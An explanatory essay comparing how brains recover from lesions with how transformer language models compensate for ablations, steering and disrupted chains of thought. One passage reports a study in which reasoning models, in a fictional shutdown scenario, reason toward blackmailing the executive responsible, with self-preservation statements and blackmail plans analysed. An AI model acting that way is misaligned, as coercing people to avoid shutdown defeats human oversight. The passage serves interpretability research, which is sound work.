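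The early test is therefore not automatically better, although it leaves less time for compensation. *Methods matter* also reports that temporary and permanent lesions have given different results in the circuit that controls eye movements. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised by the discrepancy. He pointed out that the brain operates on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

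In these birds, HVC regained its own function and no other area had to learn Nif's, so the recovery could be quick and need no practice. Otchy and colleagues reproduced the recovery in a model of HVC as a chain of groups of neurons, in which each group excites the next. Removing Nif's input left many neurons below their threshold for firing, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped before the end. Homeostatic adjustment then restored the activity. The birds' songs also slowed down and stopped early after the lesion, as the model predicted. But the model recovered in much the same way whether the neurons changed their firing threshold, their electrical resistance or the strength of their synapses, so we can't tell from it which of these changes occurred in the birds.

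Other damage to the same circuit takes much longer to overcome. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently silencing many of HVC's inhibitory neurons severely disrupted birds' songs for 30 to 90 days, after which the songs returned to something very close to the original. Adult birds could recover even after losing a brain area that young birds need in order to learn to sing, so they probably did not simply relearn the song the way they had first learned it. HVC's activity never became fully normal, and its neurons continued to fire less than usual when the birds were not singing.

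### Homeostasis within ten minutes

Compensation that takes less than a few hours can involve more than a change in activity. One example comes from the junction between nerve and muscle in fruit fly larvae. In 2006, Andrew Frank and colleagues applied a toxin that partly blocked the muscle's glutamate receptors, so each packet of transmitter produced a smaller response. Within about ten minutes, the nerve ending was releasing more packets for each nerve impulse, and the muscle's total response was close to normal again. If a toxin halves the effect of each packet, releasing twice as many restores the total.

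This fast homeostatic change counts as plasticity because the synapse itself has changed. The cells did not need to make new proteins, which would have taken longer. A change of this kind is unlikely to explain how mice recovered a planned movement within two seconds, but it is harder to rule out in animals that gained new touch responses several minutes after an amputation.

The synapses in the cerebellum that stabilized their transmission within minutes show that rapid homeostasis is not unique to flies. But the signals that drive homeostasis may take longer to build up in a mammal's cortex, which is much more complex than a fly's nerve–muscle junction.

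### Which changes can restore deprived neurons?

Researchers can use simulations to test which plasticity rules restore firing in neurons that have lost input. Sinha, Metzner and colleagues (2021), in *Growth rules for the repair of Asynchronous Irregular neuronal networks*, simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in which synapses could form and disappear. They cut off the outside input to 5% of the neurons, all in one patch. Firing inside the patch fell almost to zero. Just outside it, average firing over the next 100 seconds rose by about 8% in excitatory neurons and 19% in inhibitory ones, because these neurons had lost some of their inhibition.

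An earlier model had used the same growth rule for excitatory and inhibitory connections, so that both grew when a neuron was too quiet. That did not repair this network. A neuron that has fallen silent needs more excitation and less inhibition, and growing both kinds of connection works against its recovery. Its overactive neighbours need the opposite. Sinha and colleagues found that repair required these rules:

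| Part of the neuron | When activity is too low | When activity is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that receive excitation | Grow | Retract |
| Sites that receive inhibition | Retract | Grow |
| Outgoing branches of excitatory neurons | Retract | Grow |
| Outgoing branches of inhibitory neurons | Grow | Retract |

With these rules, overactive excitatory neurons outside the patch grew new branches, and the silent neurons inside had sites ready to receive them. Silent inhibitory neurons grew branches outward and restrained their overactive neighbours. Animal experiments have found the same pattern, with excitatory connections growing into deprived cortex and inhibitory ones growing out.

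Average firing returned to its level before the damage after about four and a half hours of simulated time. However, the neurons in the patch now tended to fire together, whereas they had previously fired irregularly and independently. Neurons that fire together can carry less information, so a network can have a normal average firing rate and still not work normally.

Real brains may recover more fully than the simulation. In rodents that had lost visual input for several days, correlations between pairs of neurons also returned towards normal. Julijana Gjorgjieva, one of the researchers, suggests in a press release from the German science news service idw that different homeostatic mechanisms restore different aspects of visual function.

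Recovery also depends on which connections change. Brendel and colleagues simulated 20 neurons that had to represent two signals, but set the incoming connections so that positive values of one signal could not excite any of the neurons. When only the connections between the neurons could learn, accuracy improved and firing fell considerably, but the network still represented those positive values poorly. The values were not reaching the neurons in a usable form, and redistributing the existing input could not fix that, so the incoming connections had to change as well.

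In *Structural-and-dynamical similarity predicts compensatory brain areas*, Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues (2023) simulated lesions to find which brain areas might adjust most. They used scans from 49 healthy people to model the connections between 68 brain regions, then deleted one region's connections at a time. After each deletion, an algorithm adjusted the inhibition in every other region until its excitatory neurons again fired about four times per second. The regions that needed the largest and longest adjustments tended to be close to the lesioned region or to share many of its connections. The algorithm only restores a normal firing rate, so the simulation can suggest where homeostatic changes would be greatest but not whether a patient would regain a lost ability.

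### Retraining after damage to motor cortex

Practice changes connections according to what the animal is trying to do, so it can restore a skill that homeostasis alone does not. In 1996, Randolph Nudo and colleagues damaged a small part of the hand area in the motor cortex of squirrel monkeys, as a small stroke would. They then used electrical stimulation to map which parts of the surrounding cortex moved the hand and which moved the elbow or shoulder.

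In an earlier experiment, monkeys with similar damage received no retraining, and they also lost some of the surrounding hand area that the stroke had spared. This time, the researchers retrained the monkeys to pick up food from small wells, which requires skilled finger movements. The surrounding hand area did not shrink, and in some monkeys it expanded into cortex that had previously controlled the elbow and shoulder. The monkeys also recovered their skill.

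The comparison suggests that practice influenced how the surviving cortex reorganized, rather than just helping the monkeys use a recovery that would have happened anyway. It doesn't prove that the altered map restored the skill, because other motor areas were intact and could have contributed, and a larger hand area might be a result of using the hand more. Unlike the finches, whose HVC had kept the song and needed only to regain its normal activity, the monkeys had lost some of the tissue that controlled their fingers.

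### Retraining a damaged model

A transformer's counterpart to this recovery is fine-tuning, further training that starts from the model's existing weights. Baroni and colleagues used it to remove every LayerNorm from GPT-2, replacing the changing divisor in each one with a constant, its average value. Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model beyond repair. When they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement, the model still worked after the last one.

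They first replaced the normalization before each MLP layer, working from the first layer to the last, then the normalizations before the attention layers, and finally the one before the unembedding. Each replacement typically made the model's predictions suddenly worse, and training brought the error down again before the next one. Replacing the normalizations before the MLP layers caused the largest jumps in error.

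Fine-tuning also trained the model's weights to perform part of LayerNorm's function. A constant divisor works only if the residual stream has a similar size at every position in the text, so Baroni and colleagues penalized variation in size during training. The model quickly learned to keep this variation small, whereas the LayerNorms had corrected it on every run.

The table shows the remaining impairment as cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct next token a lower probability. The results are for text from The Pile, excluding sequences that contain tokens missing from the fine-tuning text.

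| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original loss | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 2.5%, and an increase of 0.096 lowers it by about 9%. Baroni and colleagues expected longer training to close the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when they compared the altered models with ordinary models given equal fine-tuning. LayerNorm therefore seems to provide a small benefit that retraining does not replace.

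Retraining GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm restored its performance on familiar text, but not on everything the original model could handle. On the unfiltered version of The Pile, the retrained model's mean loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. The difference came from a very small number of sequences on which the retrained model assigned extremely high probability to wrong predictions. These sequences were absent from the filtered text, so the likely cause was tokens that the model had not encountered during fine-tuning.

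Damage can also do less harm to brains when it happens in stages. In 1969, Donald Stein and colleagues removed the same tissue from both sides of rats' brains, either in one operation or in two several weeks apart. The rats that had two operations did much better on later tests of learning. Later experiments did not always find this benefit, which varied with the brain area, the task and the time between operations.

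Time between surgeries can itself help a brain, because homeostatic changes continue and the animal keeps using the remaining tissue. Waiting makes no difference to a frozen model, and Baroni and colleagues' model kept working because they trained it between removals. They also removed a mathematical operation rather than a set of learned weights, so their experiment is only roughly comparable to the loss of brain tissue.

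An earlier experiment tested retraining after the loss of learned weights. In 2024, Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez removed the neurons in small language models that responded most to a particular concept, such as the names of places, and then retrained the models. Performance returned after a few passes through the training data. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts. This resembles the expansion of the monkeys' hand area into neighbouring cortex, although the neurons in the models were related by meaning rather than location.

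Backup heads in GPT-2-small also had related functions before the damage, but they compensated without any change to their weights. After retraining, a neuron may do something it couldn't have done right after the ablation. So if a retrained neuron represents place names, that doesn't show it was a backup in the original model.

Researchers can separate immediate compensation from the effect of retraining by testing a model right after removing a part and again after retraining it. In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks of layers from several language models, mostly from the deeper half, and then fine-tuned the models briefly. Some models could lose up to half their layers before their accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapsed. Fine-tuning improved that accuracy only slightly but greatly reduced the damage to next-token prediction, so the multiple-choice scores alone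 understate the effect of retraining.

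## When performance returns, is the same method producing it?

A monkey that can again pick food out of a small well after a stroke may be using its fingers as it did before, or it may have found another way. Reaching the same score after damage by a different method is called strategy substitution. *Harnessing the power of neuroplasticity for intervention* gives the example of a cat that has lost a hind leg. After some months the cat moves about well, but it has not recovered, because it now walks differently, on three legs.

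Rehabilitation researchers contrast recovery with compensation, by which they mean only improvement through a new method. In 2009, Mindy Levin, Jeffrey Kleim and Steven Wolf defined both terms at three levels. Sauerzopf, Chavez Panduro and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke*, still rely on their distinction:

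| Level | Recovery | Compensation in the narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Tissue that had stopped working works again | Other tissue takes on a function it did not have before |
| Movement | The person moves as before the injury | The person performs the same act with a new movement pattern |
| Task | The person succeeds with the usual limb | The person succeeds with a different limb |

The same act can count as recovery at one level and compensation at another. In *How deep is your recovery?*, Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026) describe stroke patients who can't straighten the arm to reach a glass, so they lean the trunk forward instead. They have recovered at the level of the task because they can reach and move the glass, but they do it with a different movement. Caronni and colleagues add that improvement in the chronic phase of a stroke is always compensation at the level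 of neurons, because dead neurons don't grow back and surviving neurons have to take over. By that standard the method never stays entirely the same, so a claim that a skill has returned needs to state the level at which it was checked.

### What a success score leaves out

In a standard test of skilled reaching, a rat puts a forepaw through a slot and grasps a food pellet. *Automated Assessment of Endpoint and Kinematic Features of Skilled Reaching in Rats* reports that rats with cortical damage do badly at first but often regain the success rate they had before the damage after training with the impaired limb.

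From the early 1990s, Ian Whishaw and colleagues filmed rats doing this task and found that although the rats' scores recovered after damage to the motor cortex, their original movement did not. A healthy rat rotates its forearm to turn the palm down over the pellet, then rotates it back to bring the food to its mouth. The injured rats rotated the forearm poorly and compensated by turning or shifting the whole body. In a 2013 review, Mariam Alaverdashvili and Whishaw recommended combining the success count with frame-by-frame analysis of the parts of the reach, such as aiming the paw, grasping and releasing the food. A rat that grasps as many pellets as before but still can't rotate its forearm properly has compensated.

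This kind of analysis can also distinguish between treatments. In *Long-term functional recovery and compensation after cerebral ischemia in rats* (2014), Girard, Murray and colleagues gave some rats a drug that blocks interleukin-1, an inflammatory signal, soon after a stroke. When they analyzed the rats' reaching, they found recovery in the treated rats and compensation in the untreated ones.

An unusual movement may also be only a symptom. *Refined movement analysis in the staircase test reveals differential motor deficits* describes mice whose reaches became slower over the three weeks after a stroke. Their success at getting pellets declined over the same period, so the slower reaches were evidently a worsening deficit rather than a useful new method.

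Common clinical tests have the same weakness as pellet counts. According to Sauerzopf and colleagues, two tests that experts recommend for the arm measure whether a patient can complete a task but not how the patient moves. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Recovery and/or Compensation following Injury* cites an analysis of two stroke patients who completed a reaching task with abnormal movements.

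Watching patients closely helps, but experts may disagree about what they see. Sauerzopf and colleagues asked 22 therapists to rate compensatory movements in videos of seven stroke patients drinking from a glass. The therapists agreed well about the reaching, drinking and returning phases, but poorly about how smoothly the patients moved and how well their joints worked together. The statistical uncertainty was also large. The researchers therefore advised against using therapists' ratings alone as the standard for an automatic system.

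### Making two methods give different results

An experimenter can distinguish between two methods that produce the same behaviour by creating a situation in which they would produce different behaviour. Mark Packard and James McGaugh did this in 1996 with rats in a cross-shaped maze. On every training trial, the rats started from the same arm and found food in the same side arm. They could solve the task either by going to the food's location or by always making the same turn.

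To separate these methods, Packard and McGaugh ran one probe trial on day 8 and another on day 16, starting the rat from the opposite arm. Suppose the food is to the west and the rat always starts in the south, so it turns left to reach the food. From the north, a left turn leads east. A rat that goes east is repeating its turn, while one that goes west is heading for the place where it found food.

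Three minutes before each probe, Packard and McGaugh injected either saline or the anaesthetic lidocaine into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Lidocaine silenced the injected area, and saline was the control.

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

With practice, the control rats switched from the place method to the turn method. Silencing the caudate on day 16 brought the place method back at once. The rats had no chance to learn it in those three minutes, so they must have kept it while using the other one. This kind of substitution resembles the unmasking of a latent input because the alternative already exists, but the alternative must also be strong enough. On day 8, rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference, presumably because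 they had not yet formed a reliable turning habit.

A transfer test changes the task so that one method works less well than the other. Damage to the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, can leave people unable to recognize words at a glance, although they can still write and understand speech. Many of them read by identifying one letter at a time. They may get most words right, but each extra letter slows them down, whereas a skilled reader reads a six-letter word about as quickly as a three-letter one. Testing them with longer words can therefore reveal the different method, and so would showing each word only briefly.

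Raphaël Gaillard and colleagues (2006) compared one patient's reading before and after surgeons removed a small piece of this region to treat epilepsy. Word length did not affect the patient's reading time before the operation, but afterwards the patient took longer to read longer words.

Detailed measurements can also show that the method has stayed the same. Risa Kawai and colleagues (2015) used the same timed lever-pressing task as Otchy and colleagues. Each rat developed its own elaborate routine of movements to fill the 700 milliseconds between the two presses. Kawai and colleagues then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides and let the rats recover without practice. When the rats returned to the task, each had the same timing and the same routine as before.

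Many routines could fill 700 milliseconds, so a rat that had to invent a new one would be unlikely to arrive at its old one. Kawai and colleagues concluded that the skill had survived outside the motor cortex. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never mastered the timing, so this area seems necessary for learning the skill but not for performing it later. The result doesn't conflict with Whishaw's, because grasping a pellet takes much finer control of the paw than pressing a lever. Other areas could have adjusted during the recovery period, so an identical movement doesn't prove that the brain produces it in the same way.

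### How substitution misplaces a function

Strategy substitution can make a needed brain area look unnecessary. If Packard and McGaugh had silenced the caudate on day 16 but tested the rats only from the usual start, the rats would probably still have found the food by going to its location. The caudate would have seemed to do nothing, although it normally controlled the rats' choices at that stage of training.

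Substitution can also make a substitute area look like the one that normally performs a function. The probe trials suggest that well-trained rats rely on the hippocampus to find the food mainly when the caudate is silenced. If the experimenter then silenced the hippocampus as well and the rats got lost, the result could be mistaken for evidence that they normally rely on the hippocampus.

A second inactivation shows which area supports the recovered performance, but not which area supported performance before the damage. In O'Shea and colleagues' experiment, the right premotor cortex helped after magnetic pulses disturbed the left, but the left could still lead in an undisturbed brain. To find out what an area normally does, researchers also need to silence it alone in an intact animal and use a test that distinguishes between the possible methods.

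### Second attempts in a frozen model

In one forward pass, a transformer runs each layer once and produces one set of logits. Later heads can restore part of an ablated head's contribution, but no layer can use the finished prediction to redo the computation.

A different method could still take over within the same forward pass if two routes to the answer run in parallel. For example, a model might continue 2, 4, 6, 8 either by working out the difference between the numbers or by recalling a familiar list. If ablation disabled one route, the other could still give 10. Testing the model on 17, 40, 63 would help show which route remains, since recall is unlikely to help with that sequence. By contrast, a backup head that copies "Mary" to the output uses the same method in a different component.

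In a longer answer, the model can also make a second attempt in writing. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the extended text, so its input changes at every step while its weights stay frozen. After making a mistake, it can write "wait", and that word influences everything it writes afterwards.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for such restarts while disturbing a model throughout its answer with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They chose the vectors using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, often with a recognizable meaning. They asked the model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and added the vector for an unrelated feature at one layer while it processed every token.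 They adjusted the strength so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100. A second language model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt.

In one case, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions, and it began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, and it started the explanation again. Its score rose from 0 to 75 on the second attempt, although the steering was still on and the new explanation included an irrelevant law from optics.

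Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of these restarts improved the answer, so the rate of successful recovery was 3.8%. In four smaller models it was below 1%. Without steering, the models didn't restart once in 7,892 answers. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate of 3.6%. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they exclude any answer that drifted back to the topic without comment.

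### Reading the mistake or resisting the disturbance

A restart might mean that the model had detected the disturbance in its own activity, or only that it had read its off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model, without steering, the opening of a steered answer as if it had just written it. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a good second attempt harder.

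It is less clear what keeps the model on topic after it restarts. McKenzie and colleagues scored steered text in three conditions, using 447 cases of recovery:

| Text before the part they scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own answer up to its correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The other half could come from internal resistance to the steering, or the model's own correction might be more helpful to read than a general passage on the topic. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

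Some evidence suggests that particular internal features contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't. Ablating these features (setting them to zero) reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas ablating random features with similar activity did not. On 20 new questions, ablating the 26 features reduced recoveries by 30–45%. About half of the features were no more active when the text was off topic, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

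The model recovered while the disturbance was still present, as did the monkeys whose choices improved while their parietal cortex stayed silent. Learning probably contributed to the monkeys' recovery. The model's weights could not change, but it could read its own earlier text.

### Removing a step of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a researcher deletes one step and the answer stays right, the step may have been unimportant, another step may contain the same information, or the model may have written the missing step again.

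Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems, then added a phrase that made the model answer immediately, so it could not rewrite the missing steps. They used only problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning, and kept deleting steps as long as the model still answered reliably and the remaining text was plausible. Their most effective procedure kept an average of 18% to 31% of the steps written up to the point where the model could first answer, depending on the model and the problem set. The models still answered reliably without the other steps.

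Such redundancy causes the same problem for tests that remove one step at a time as for tests that ablate one head at a time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) bases part of its score on the fraction of steps whose removal changes the answer, so two steps that state the same essential result would both count as unnecessary.

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested whether deleted content reappears. They gave four reasoning models a fictional scenario in which an AI system is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail, cut them off before each sentence, and generated 100 new continuations. If the deleted idea came back later, they cut the text there and tried again. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep it out.

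Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed how the models responded. Plans for blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them changed the responses more. Under a simpler measure, which replaced a sentence but let its content return later, all types of sentence had seemed roughly equally important. That measure hid the importance of the plans because their content could reappear, just as a substitute strategy can hide the importance of a brain area.

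The comparison is imperfect because continuations in which a plan never reappears may also differ from the others in other ways. The results also come from only one scenario. *Thought Anchors* (2025) nevertheless reports a similar result from new continuations of another model's reasoning. Sentences about planning or managing uncertainty mattered more than sentences containing calculations or recalled facts.

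### Recovering from a wrong step

An inserted error gives the model something to correct as well as a gap to fill. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, openly correct it, or reach the right answer without mentioning the error.

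Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge, and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Human checks suggest that the last figure is too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. But difficulty still made a large difference when Jia and Mu used only one kind of error, changing a number or an operation. These changes led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

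As with the rats, it is much harder to tell how the model reached its right answers than to count them. Another language model classified the answers as open corrections or silent recoveries, and the share it labeled silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions it was given. Two human annotators were far more consistent, agreeing with each other on 97.4% of 500 cases across all the categories, but they often disagreed with the labels Jia and Mu had used.

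The length of a model's reasoning can also help show whether it recovered by the same method. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning of nine models on problems that all of them had solved before. The models usually still reached the right answer, but often wrote more to get there. QwQ-32B's reasoning became 167% longer on average when an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph replaced one step, but only 16% longer when a wrong step was added. A score based on final answers would not have shown this extra reasoning, just as a pellet count does not show a rat's extra body movements.

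Expressing doubt seems to help models recover. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most disruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences. But when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning so far in a more assertive style, keeping its meaning, the models expressed doubt only about half as often as usual and made more mistakes. Adding the word "Wait" after a disruption generally improved recovery on logic problems, although it changed no weights and supplied no information about the problem. The improvement reached 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated train of thought had interrupted the reasoning early on.

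### Single-token and long-answer tests

The length of the answer therefore affects what an ablation study can show. If a researcher ablates a head and measures only the next token's logit, any recovery must have happened within that forward pass, because the model has written nothing since the damage. If the model writes several paragraphs before the researcher scores its conclusion, the final score doesn't show whether the model recovered within each pass or made a mistake, read it and corrected it.

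A researcher can prevent written corrections even when studying a long answer. The undamaged model writes the answer, and the damaged model reads that text and predicts each token from the correct text before it. Its own predictions never become part of the input, so it can neither build on its mistakes nor correct them. Letting the damaged model write freely in a separate test would show the combined effect of building on mistakes and correcting them. To measure the effect of the corrections alone, the researcher would have to remove them from the text and, as Macar and colleagues did, keep them from coming back.

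## Why would a network that was never damaged compensate for damage?

Ordinary inputs never ablate a layer, so self-repair protects a language model from damage that doesn't occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues point out that this looks like a waste of parameters. It is also hard to see how training could produce self-repair. Each training step estimates how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on real text, then adjusts the weights to lower that error. A component that did nothing until another one failed would not affect the error, so training would not build or maintain it. Gong and colleagues describe a perfectly dormant backup, whose gradient is exactly zero while the primary component works.

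The two possible explanations are that components did fail during training, or that the responses that reduce an ablation's effect also do something useful in an intact model.

### Dropout and failures during training

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup heads in GPT-2-small, suggested that dropout had caused them. Dropout disables random units during training, so the model has to predict text with some of its parts missing. If a primary component were absent on one step in ten, its backup would affect the error on those steps, and training could strengthen it. This example only roughly describes ordinary dropout, which disables scattered units rather than whole heads.

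Dropout can't be necessary for compensation, because the Hydra effect occurs in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does rule out dropout as a general explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

The evidence on whether dropout explains self-repair is thin and mixed. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, but it was weaker than in GPT-2. Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in using separate matrices to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, which could equally explain the weaker suppression. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover in GPT-2 grew steadily during further training on the task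 with two names. It proposes that dropout helped create more backup heads, but the experiment did not test this hypothesis.

Dropout might encourage backup heads but discourage another source of compensation, opposition between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in GPT-2 or Phi, and they tentatively connect this to the dropout in both designs. The connection is plausible, since a layer that cancels part of its neighbour's output could do harm whenever dropout removes some of that output.

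McGrath and colleagues propose "natural dropout" to replace the dropout hypothesis. If gradient descent occasionally broke a component, any other component that could do the same job would start to affect the error, and training could strengthen it until the broken one recovered. They stress that this is conjecture.

The nearest evidence comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which followed attention heads in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Some heads that had done a particular job later did it weakly or not at all, without a drop in the models' performance. For example, successor heads respond to an item such as "Thursday" by raising the logit of "Friday". This behaviour eventually declined, but performance on a task that uses these heads did not.

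So components do lose functions during training, but this doesn't establish that natural dropout occurs. Other heads may have taken over gradually as their weights changed, which would be plasticity. Tigges and colleagues also suggest that fewer successor heads may have remained, each with more influence. Sudden failures would be hard to detect because, for most of training, the saved versions of these models are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and a head could break and recover between two of them.

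### Iterative inference

Another explanation doesn't depend on the network ever having been damaged. In 2017, Klaus Greff, Rupesh Srivastava and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the layers of some deep networks refine one estimate step by step, rather than each computing something new, as was usually thought. Rushing and Nanda apply this idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, to self-repair. On this account, the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error.

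Suppose the correct value is 10, the guess starts at 0, and each of four layers removes half of the remaining error:

| After layer | Intact | Layer 2 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 8.75 |

Layer 2 contributes 2.5 in the intact network, but removing it lowers the final value by only 0.625. Layers 3 and 4 receive a larger error than usual and make larger corrections, which replace three quarters of the missing 2.5. All four layers are useful on every input, which can explain why training maintains them even though the network is never damaged.

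Rushing and Nanda describe a version of this for tasks such as copying a name. An early component writes a signal that a name is needed. Several later heads can respond to that signal, and the earliest one copies the name and also writes a second signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal is still in the residual stream but the second is missing, so a later head copies the name.

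To look for such marks, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the residual stream that feeds the same head and ran the model again. The direct effect of "self-repressing" heads, such as head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, then fell, and it fell further as more output was added. We would expect this if a head's output marked its own task as complete. However, other heads had a larger direct effect when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

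The backup name movers provide further support, since they sometimes copy names on ordinary text and also did so when they received an earlier residual stream. Giving a late head an earlier stream amounts to zero-ablating everything in between, so the second result comes from another ablation, not from normal operation. The behaviour on ordinary text is better evidence, and it also explains the puzzle about gradients. A head that is nearly idle on one kind of sentence can still lower the error on others, so training will maintain it.

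Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. They had the impression that self-repair does not occur for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or for previous-token heads, which pass on information from the preceding token. They suggest that nearly every input needs these operations, so the model may have dedicated heads for them. Other operations may be too complex to repeat in several layers. In the task with two names, for example, the heads that steer attention away from "John" must act before the name movers do. Even if a late layer had the information that this step was missing, too few layers might remain to perform the step and use its result.

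### Skipped layers in models of tables

Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tested the hypothesis in six transformers that make predictions from tables. Each model receives rows with known labels, such as patients with and without a disease, and predicts the labels of other rows in a forward pass, with its weights frozen.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues skipped one layer at a time on 49 datasets. Skipping an early layer generally did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late layer did little or none. Final accuracy alone couldn't show whether later layers had repaired the damage or the skipped layer had never mattered, so they trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn that layer's activity into a prediction. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the predictions often got worse at first and then recovered over the following layers, most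 clearly in a model called TabPFN(v2). The predictions generally did not recover when they skipped the first layer.

Part of the initial drop may come from the method. Each decoder was trained on intact activity at its own depth, so it may read the activity after a skip poorly even if the information is still there. Part of the recovery could then be the activity returning to the format the decoders were trained on.

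Under pure iterative inference, a model should recover from early damage because more layers remain to correct it. In the worked example, removing layer 1 also leaves a final value of 8.75, although that layer contributes 5, so the later layers restore seven eighths of the loss. Real models fail to recover from early damage, so their first layer must do something other than refine a guess.

TabICL and LimiX-2M tolerated the loss of early layers better than the other models did, and both process the table extensively before the first of these layers. LimiX-16M lacks LimiX-2M's preprocessing step and depended more on its early layers. Rezaei Balef and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly convert the input into a form that later layers can refine.

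They also trained a small model with a single layer that ran up to six times in a row. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers, and clearly better than a single layer that ran once. Repeated refinement is therefore enough for these tasks, at least at this small scale. This does not show that ordinary models work by repetition. Swapping their layers generally made predictions worse, so the layers are not interchangeable.

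### Compensation as a by-product

Iterative inference is one version of a broader view that compensation is a side effect of processes that serve the intact model. The clearest example is the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after finding that normalization contributes to self-repair. They add that this finding does not show that all self-repair is a by-product.

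Copy suppression also plausibly keeps the model from being too confident in normal operation. Training penalizes a model according to the probability it gives the correct token, and raising a probability that is already high reduces the penalty very little. If a model goes from 99% to 99.9% on one of two possible tokens, its penalty falls by 0.009 when that token is correct and rises by 2.3 when it is wrong. The change lowers the average penalty only if that token is correct more than about 99.6% of the time.

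McDougall and colleagues measured how each head in GPT-2-small affects overconfidence, which is how far the model's probabilities exceed its accuracy. Most heads increased it, but the copy-suppression head in layer 10 stood out for reducing it. That role can explain why such a head suppresses less after an ablation weakens a prediction, even if the network was never damaged before.

McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect of these heads rather than the reason they form. The heads might form to correct crude copying by earlier layers, or to counter a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use one matrix for both input and output. The second explanation can't account for the suppression heads in Pythia, which uses two separate matrices. They proposed testing the copying explanation by checking whether suppression appears alongside copying during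 training.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a sequence of this kind in Pythia. For a period early in training, the models assigned more probability to the wrong name, "John", because it had appeared twice. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, although its predictions of general text were still improving. In all four models tested, the margin for the right name rose when an average replaced the output of the heads that copied the repeated name.

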